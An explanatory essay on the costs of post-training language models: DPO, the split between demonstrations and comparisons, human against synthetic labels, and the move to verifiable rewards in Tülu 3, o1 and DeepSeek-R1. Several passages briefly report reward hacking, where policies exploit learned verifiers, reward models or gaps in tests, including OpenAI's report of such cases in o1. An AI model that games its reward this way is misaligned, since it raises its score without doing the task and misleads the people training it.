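Before training, π and π₀ are the same model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to 0.63 with β at 0.1, so training keeps raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

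PPO has to generate new answers throughout training, but DPO works from a fixed set of comparisons. A DPO run therefore takes little enough compute for a university group to repeat it hundreds of times.

### Demonstrations against comparisons

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) considered a team with a base model, a list of prompts and no labels. They set budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, each either a demonstration or a comparison, and varied the share of demonstrations: 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. The model trained on the demonstrations first and then on the comparisons. They tested the splits separately on summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school maths, in more than 1,000 training runs. The main models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion.

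With fewer than 1,000 examples, it was best to collect only demonstrations. With larger budgets, results improved as the share of comparisons rose, and about three comparisons to one demonstration often worked best. A set of 5,000 examples that was 25% demonstrations did as well on summarisation, helpfulness and maths as a set of 20,000 that was 75% demonstrations. The larger set's additional 13,750 demonstrations and 1,250 comparisons therefore made almost no difference.

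Cutting out demonstrations was a mistake, especially in maths. One test problem was to find the price of a pair of boots, which was $104. The base model gave "$200" with no working. After training on 10,000 comparisons and no demonstrations, the model wrote numbered steps but kept repeating the same line. After training on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, it solved the problem in the required format. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold start problem, and report that spending under 10% of the budget on demonstrations improved results on maths tests by 15–20%.

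Their explanation is that DPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. A base model that rarely works through a problem in steps has to change a lot, and a few demonstrations give it a better starting point. Weakening the penalty helped a little, which is consistent with this explanation. Adding demonstrations brought more gradual gains in instruction following, where the base model's style was closer to what was wanted. Comparisons also helped least in maths, where even the best split was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

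These results assume that a demonstration costs the same as a comparison. The team also tried costs for a demonstration ranging from ten times that of a comparison to a fifth of it. After some initial demonstrations, the money was still better spent on comparisons, unless demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

The price of human labels is uncertain. The paper estimates that a human demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison, but the prices it cites, $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, give a ratio of 0.75 to 1.5. The demonstration price comes from work on building benchmarks. A careful answer to an open-ended request probably costs more, which would strengthen the argument for comparisons.

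### Can a small model find the split for a larger one?

Labs can't afford to train a large model on five different splits just to compare them. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could use a small model to find the best split for a large one. They used the same four skills and five splits, with up to 15,000 examples in most experiments. Their models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families and mostly had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, though the maths and instruction-following tests went up to 14 billion. As well as DPO, they tried GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several new outputs for each prompt and favours those that beat the group's average.

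The best split for small models was not reliably the best for large ones, so the team looked for every split that scored close to the best. With a 5% tolerance, for example, if the best split scores 60, any split that scores at least 57 counts as close. With a 10% tolerance, the acceptable splits for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models covered 55–75% of the possible range on most tasks.

Scores rise slowly once a model has several thousand examples, so a small loss in score can correspond to a large amount of data. This is why a good split can be worth four times the data, as found earlier, even if it raises the score only slightly. The split therefore matters more to a lab that is still deciding how many labels to buy than to one that has already bought them.

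Wang and colleagues turned their result into a procedure. A lab tries the five splits on the smallest model in a family, finds the range that comes within 5% or 10% of the best, and uses the middle of that range for the large model. In their tests, this gave an acceptable split for the larger model 94.3% of the time at the 5% tolerance and 97.1% at the 10% tolerance. They also checked how often splits taken from the small model were acceptable, compared with simply dividing the budget in half:

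| Task and model family | Tolerance | Splits from the small model | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 | 5% | 90% | 60% |
| Helpfulness, Llama | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Llama | 10% | 95% | 70% |
| Instruction following, Qwen 2.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The search on the small model cost about $2 in computing. The procedure saves compute but not labels, because trying every split of a 10,000-example budget requires 10,000 demonstrations for one end of the range and 10,000 comparisons for the other, twice what the lab meant to buy. Leaving out the all-demonstration and all-comparison splits would still require 7,500 of each. A lab could instead search with public or synthetic data, but it would then have to assume that the best split was the same for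 its own labels.

Some of the wide ranges are also weak evidence about the split. On helpfulness, training barely improved the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, so nearly any split came close to the best. The summarisation scores are doubtful because they use ROUGE, a metric that measures word overlap with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues had found that ROUGE agreed with raters only about 50% of the time on summaries from models trained with human feedback, no better than chance.

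### What $1,000 buys

Each comparison in both studies used labels from one source, either human or synthetic. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources at equal cost. It estimates that a human comparison costs $1.30, while a synthetic one costs $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. At those prices, $1,000 buys about 769 human comparisons, 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness, or 51,500 synthetic ones for summarisation.

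To make each synthetic example, an 8-billion-parameter model took on a persona, wrote a conversation or a Reddit-style post, and produced two candidate answers. A 32-billion-parameter model then judged the pair 32 times, with the order shuffled, and the majority verdict decided the result. For helpfulness, writing all the text cost $15.56 and judging it cost $1,052.67. Using a single verdict per pair would have cut the price to about a twentieth of a cent per example, but it would have added some noise, since individual verdicts matched the majority 92% of the time.

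The team trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, first on the preferred answers and then, using DPO, on the comparisons. An AI judge compared the models' outputs with reference answers. The judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as the two agreed with each other, but the team checked this on only 50 comparisons per task.

Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then the gains stopped. More data made Olmo 3 worse. Its helpfulness win rate fell from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 level, and the share of answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that data quality limited the gains, since one small model wrote all the data and one judge labelled it.

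For the same money, human data did little to improve the models. On helpfulness, they ended close to where they had started after training on 769 human examples. On summarisation, Qwen 2.5's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 examples, and it took about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to return to its starting level.

The team then gave human data $13,000, enough for 10,000 examples and thirteen times the largest synthetic budget:

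| Model | Helpfulness: human data at $13,000 against the best synthetic result | Summarisation: the same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Human higher | Human lower, 59% against 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Human higher | Human lower |
| Olmo 3 7B | Human lower | Human lower |

Helpfulness results from human data were still improving at that point, so a lab with a large budget might do better with human data. The summarisation result is harder to interpret, because the judge's instructions may have favoured the synthetic data. The judge had to reject summaries longer than the post and ignore whether a summary sounded human. Models trained on human comparisons wrote summaries averaging 213 tokens, while those trained on synthetic comparisons averaged 92.

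### Why mixtures failed

With a budget of $13,000, the team tried mixing the two sources, spending between 95% and 99% on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Nearly every mixture did worse than the better source alone, and some did worse than either source alone. For Llama's summaries, the mixtures won 52–56% of the time.

Human examples cost more than synthetic ones, so they made up a much smaller share of these mixtures than of the budget. On helpfulness, 5% of the budget bought about 64,000 synthetic examples, and the other 95% bought 9,500 human ones. The numbers were roughly equal only when 99% of the budget went to human data. The experiment therefore shows that training on everything in one run is a poor way to combine the sources. It did not test a small set of human examples chosen to correct particular faults, which the paper leaves to future work.

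The result is also consistent with the success of Tülu's mixture of human and model-written data. Tülu was tested on six abilities, and each dataset could contribute something the others lacked, whereas here both sources were used to teach the same skill.

Human data also varied widely in quality. One dataset inferred preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and models trained on it performed worse than their base models. Filtering by subject and score did not fix this. Reddit users upvote jokes as well as helpful answers, and their comments are not written in the style of an assistant.

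### Where the $1.30 came from

The price for human work comes from a single project with a different purpose. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers try to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful replies. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk received $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. Crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 for 38,961 conversations, or $1.54 each. Dividing the same total by the roughly 45,000 examples in the public release gives about $1.30.

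But that price covers a whole conversation. Most conversations had one to four turns, and the worker compared two replies at each turn. At three comparisons per conversation, each comparison would cost about $0.50. But the worker also had to write one side of the conversation, and Ganguli and colleagues say that engineering and compute raised the total cost at least tenfold.

How a lab pays its workers can affect quality as well as price. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a regular group of about 30 workers, half from Mechanical Turk and half mostly paid by the hour through Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, partly because they were paid by the task, which encouraged them to finish conversations quickly.

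Banerjee's conclusions hold for any price between $1.00 and $1.60 per human comparison. Even at $0.50, 10,000 comparisons would cost $5,000, more than ten times the few hundred dollars at which synthetic data levelled off. The exact price matters more to a lab deciding whether it can afford human data.

### Did the early labs choose badly?

By the standard of these experiments, the early labs chose reasonably well. WebGPT's 6,000 demonstrations made up about 22% of its labels, and InstructGPT's 13,000 made up about 28%, if each of its 33,000 rankings counts as one label. Both shares are close to the one-in-four split that worked well in 2025. The match depends partly on that way of counting, however, because each ranking contains between 6 and 36 comparisons. Counting those separately would reduce InstructGPT's share of demonstrations to between 1% and 6%.

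OpenAI also got some demonstrations from its raters' judgments, without asking the raters to write them. It trained text-davinci-001 on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7, much as Banerjee's team trained on the preferred answer in each comparison. Part of the budget therefore did not have to be split between ratings and demonstrations.

Other differences suggest that early labs needed more demonstrations than the later results imply. GPT-3 probably had a worse cold start problem than a modern base model, which has likely seen many chatbot answers in its pretraining data. Early labs also had to train a reward model, and Gao's experiments suggest that money spent on a small set of comparisons might have been wasted.

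Compute also cost them more. The later studies could almost ignore this cost because they used small models and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed. Wang's team put compute for even their most expensive kind of training at $0.0003 per example. Stiennon's 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning would cost about $13,400 at $1.75 an hour, the rental price Raghavendra's team used. Spread over 64,832 comparisons, that is $0.21 each, or nearly a third of a $0.67 label, before counting any failed runs.

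The choice of split matters more when the budget is measured in GPU time. Wang and colleagues did this for maths, where DPO took two to three times as much GPU time per example as supervised training. For Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, only one split came within 5% of the best under that budget.

OpenAI could not realistically have used synthetic labels when it collected data for InstructGPT. It had no model that followed instructions reliably enough to judge 100,000 pairs of answers, and Anthropic did not publish Constitutional AI until December 2022. Later labs could buy synthetic comparisons for a cent or two because others had already paid to make models that follow instructions. The model that wrote Banerjee's synthetic data had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, and the price of $0.0102 does not include the cost of that training.

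## Why did post-training compute move to tasks with checkable answers?

Reward models and unit tests can both score new outputs without a rater, but a lab has to keep buying comparisons from raters to keep a reward model up to date. A unit test gives the same result for a program at any point in training, so a lab can continue as long as it has compute and problems the model has not mastered.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained an experimental model for 10,400 steps on checkable rewards alone (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). For the model it released, it used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task better.

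### One training step under each reward

Suppose a lab is training a model to write programs:

| | Reward model | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Raters compare thousands of outputs, and the lab trains a reward model on their choices | People write or collect problems with tests |
| Scoring a program | The reward model reads it and predicts how much raters would like it | A sandbox runs it and records whether it passes |
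| Updating the policy | Training makes high-scoring programs more probable | Training makes passing programs more probable |
| After many steps | The lab needs new comparisons | The tests still work, but the lab may need harder problems |

DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question 16 times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For programs that earn 1 for passing and 0 for failing, if 4 of the 16 pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. Using the group's average also removes the need for PPO's value function, which is usually a network about as large as the policy.

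If a model writes 16 programs for a problem and all of them fail, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. DeepSeek's base model started at 15.6% on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad. At that rate the chance is 93%, though the model's success rate varied from problem to problem. Better base models are probably the main reason that checkable rewards became worth scaling up, years after OpenAI and others had begun testing generated code automatically.

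### Verifiers for school mathematics

A program can also mark a solution to a mathematics problem by comparing its final answer with the correct one. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used this method to train a model to judge solutions. They had people write 8,500 school-level problems with worked solutions, called GSM8K, and kept 7,500 for training. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the worked solutions, had it write 100 new solutions to each training problem, and marked these by their final answers. This gave them 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone having to read them.

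They used these labels to train a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. A rough extrapolation suggests that a model trained only by imitation would have needed 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems.

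The verifier was still a learned model, and the policy could produce wrong solutions that it scored highly. With a 6-billion-parameter model, results improved as the number of solutions generated per problem rose to about 400, then got worse, probably because a larger search finds more of these wrong solutions. The labels also marked solutions as correct when they reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

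### 800,000 labels for single steps

OpenAI next paid people to check the reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had raters mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K. The raters supplied nearly 1.09 million labels, but the team dropped those used for quality control and those from tasks a rater could not complete. If each label took ten seconds, which is only a guess, the raters worked about 3,000 hours.

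The team used automatic marking to help decide which solutions to send to the raters. They mostly chose solutions with wrong answers that the current reward model rated highly, since the model must have scored at least one step wrongly. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as an ordinary one. Raters also saved effort by stopping at the first mistake.

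The reward model trained on these labels picked correct solutions to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers, even though the second model had trained on roughly ten times as many solutions.

That result seemed to favour more human labelling, but Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek later avoided learned reward models for reasoning, because a policy can exploit them during long training and retraining them takes more compute. The two findings are compatible because Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to choose among finished solutions and did not train the policy against it.

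Researchers have also found ways to label steps without raters. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes work that builds labels automatically or takes them from formal verification tools. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into the language of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and gets its labels from Lean. A bad translation can make Lean reject a correct step. An audit of one class of rejected steps found sound mathematics in 26 of 30 cases, so the project left such classes out of its training data.

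### Replacing the reward model

Using checkable rewards to train a general assistant required few changes to existing methods. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) kept the usual reinforcement learning objective with its KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. They called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

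In 2024, the Tülu 3 team used 29,946 prompts for this stage. Half were mathematics problems from MATH and GSM8K, the latter written for Cobbe's team in 2021. The other half were instructions with a constraint that a program could check, such as a length limit. In the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, this stage raised the MATH score from 59.9% to 67.3% and the average over all tests except safety from 79.0 to 80.0. The score on HumanEval, a coding test that the stage did not target, fell from 97.2% to 95.9%.

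In smaller experiments, adding a reward model's scores to the automatic checks gave worse results on GSM8K and noisier results overall. Preferences still mattered elsewhere in the recipe, since training with these checks came after preference training with DPO, and PPO's value function worked best when it started from a reward model.

Checkable rewards did not end over-optimization either. When the team weakened the KL penalty, which let the policy move further from its starting point, its average score across all tests usually fell. Rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems did not prevent damage to other skills. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the Tülu 3 stage as small, but says people now see it as a precursor to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

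### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released an early version of its first such model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME exams with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy kept rising as OpenAI put more compute into reinforcement learning and as the model spent more time on each problem. When a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers per problem, much as Cobbe's verifier had done, o1 reached 93%.

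The announcement does not specify the reward. *o1 a technical primer* notes how little OpenAI revealed about the method. The large gains in mathematics and programming make checkable rewards likely, but that is an inference.

DeepSeek published the reward it used to train R1-Zero, an experimental model that started from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning. A program compared the model's answers with known ones or ran its code against tests, and the model earned a second reward for putting its working and its answer in the required format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Its working also grew longer, and it began to go back over its own steps.

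R1-Zero generated 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million in total, 21 times as many as InstructGPT generated during its reinforcement learning. Many of R1-Zero's answers were thousands of tokens long. Even at two minutes each, a person would have needed 177,000 hours to judge all 5.3 million.

R1-Zero's post-training used no human demonstrations, but Guo and colleagues note that its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. They argue that adding demonstrations in post-training might have limited the model, because people tend to leave checking and backtracking out of the solutions they write.

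R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek brought back much of the older training method for the released model, R1. It first fine-tuned on thousands of examples in a conversational style, and later on about 800,000 more. Of these, 600,000 were reasoning examples that the model had written and DeepSeek had filtered for correctness. DeepSeek also trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons judged by another of its models.

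The final stage, which included the preference rewards, raised R1's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its AIME score barely changed. The win rate may overstate the improvement users would notice, because DeepSeek produced its preference comparisons with a prompt format borrowed from a similar benchmark.

### How many people and how much compute?

OpenAI's reasoning team grew from about a dozen people to more than 300, according to Ashvin Nair in Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*. Nair worked on o1 and its successor o3 before leaving OpenAI for Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. The larger team was about twice the size of OpenAI's entire research staff in the summer of 2022. It grew as o1 became a product and as safety, tooling and deployment work expanded, so the total does not mean that 300 people were designing rewards.

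Compute is harder to compare, because developers tend to publish GPU counts and training settings without giving a share of total compute. Two reports illustrate this. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers post-trained an open base model, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) covers a model that the US company Arcee built from scratch with partners.

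| Model | Published detail about reinforcement learning | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 60 petaflop/s-days | 1.6% of pretraining |
| Tülu 3 405B, 2024 | 46 hours on 256 GPUs | About 11,800 GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | 10,400 steps of 512 answers | At most about 2.4% of pretraining |
| Trinity Large, 2026 | A "short" stage on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs | A small share, with no figure |
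| Rufus-Air, 2026 | 8 to 32 machines, against 64 for supervised fine-tuning | No share without the hours |

The figure for R1-Zero is an estimate. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took about 38,000 petaflop/s-days. Reinforcement learning takes about ten operations per parameter for each token: two to generate it, two for the KL penalty and six for training. It would have taken about 900 petaflop/s-days in total even if every answer had reached the maximum length. Its share of GPU time was probably higher than its share of operations, because GPUs run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

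The upper bound for R1-Zero is fifteen times InstructGPT's figure, but post-training compute may hardly have changed relative to pretraining. The clearer shift in early 2025 was within post-training, where almost all of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used checkable rewards. We can't tell from DeepSeek's numbers how the largest US labs divided their compute, then or since.

The shift to tasks with checkable answers was not universal. For Trinity Large, Sirovatka and colleagues spent most of their cluster time on pretraining, which used 17 trillion tokens, and had to keep post-training light. They used checkable rewards for tasks with an objective test and a learned reward model for the rest. They called the resulting model a preliminary release, and it solved 24% of the 2025 AIME problems.

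Rufus-Air solved 88% of the same problems, although both models use 12 to 13 billion parameters per token. Reinforcement learning doesn't explain the gap, because Rufus-Air had already reached 91% after supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning stage that followed lowered that score by about three points but raised its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 68% to 74%. Rufus-Air's fine-tuning data included answers written by DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models, much as Tülu's had included answers from OpenAI's models.

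Imitation on that scale, with three passes through 44.5 billion tokens, took about 111 petaflop/s-days by the usual rule for estimating training compute. That is more than all of InstructGPT's post-training.

### Slow tests, weak tests and no tests

Checking code by running it can slow training. DeepSeek did not use large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 improved little on those tasks. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four small code models. Running tests nearly doubled the training time for two of the models. A faster check, which looks for errors without running the program, did better overall on three of the four. However, some of the differences are tiny. One model's HumanEval scores under the two rewards, 84.8% and 85.4%, differ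 by one problem.

Models can also exploit gaps in a test. Earlier work on code had found this, and OpenAI reported instances of reward hacking when it tested o1. Even training on a sound test may improve only the skill the test covers. Nair told Latent Space that reinforcement learning does not generalise beyond the tasks in training, so developers have to include economically useful work in the training set.

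Much of what people want from a model can't be checked with a test. OpenAI's human evaluators strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. After seven stages of post-training, Rufus-Air had a win rate of 38.6% on a creative writing benchmark, while the original developer's post-trained version of the same base model had 60.3%. A final stage of RLHF raised Rufus-Air's win rate to 53.0%.

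Developers have responded with written rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, each with a positive or negative weight, and an AI judge decides whether the answer meets each one. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might add 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and subtract 4 for recommending a dangerous dose, so an answer that did both would score 1.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls such rewards "semi-verifiable" and concludes that training can tolerate errors by the judge, though it does not identify which errors do harm. Its title may be too reassuring for long training runs, because AI judges can favour length and style. Chang and colleagues were more cautious and ordered their stages mainly by how easily the model could exploit the reward. Mathematics and code came first, followed by instruction following with a rubric, where the model was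 already close to what the judge rewarded. General preferences came last.

### Did the human cost fall or move?

Scoring one more answer came to require almost no human work, but people still had to write each problem, find the correct answer and make sure the test was fair. Amazon's team commissioned no new human annotation, but it relied on 17 public datasets that others had made.

Tasks also become less useful as models improve. Chang and colleagues removed prompts that their model already solved, because it would learn nothing from them. OpenAI said in 2024 that the best models did so well on GSM8K and MATH that these tests no longer distinguished between them. A careful adult can write a GSM8K problem, but it usually takes an expert to write a problem that challenges a current model.

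Tasks with many steps need even more work. For *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark in which models use several tools to answer a question, people corrected the model's plan, then marked each step and rewrote any that were wrong before letting the model continue. This produced a reliable final answer that a program could use for marking, and step labels much like those in PRM800K.

Reusing a rubric can still greatly reduce the cost of expert grading. Suppose a doctor who charges $500 an hour takes an hour to write a rubric for one question. If the model answers the question 16 times on each of ten passes through the data, the rubric is used on 160 answers, and the doctor's time costs about $3 per answer. If the doctor spent ten minutes judging each answer instead, it would cost about $83 per answer.

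The total cost could still be large, since rubrics for 10,000 questions at $500 each would cost $5 million, not far below the $6–8 million that Lambert estimated Meta had spent on preference data for Llama 2. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) still lists collecting enough feedback among the field's unsolved problems. It also finds that RLHF remains the dominant method for alignment, even as checkable rewards have improved reasoning.
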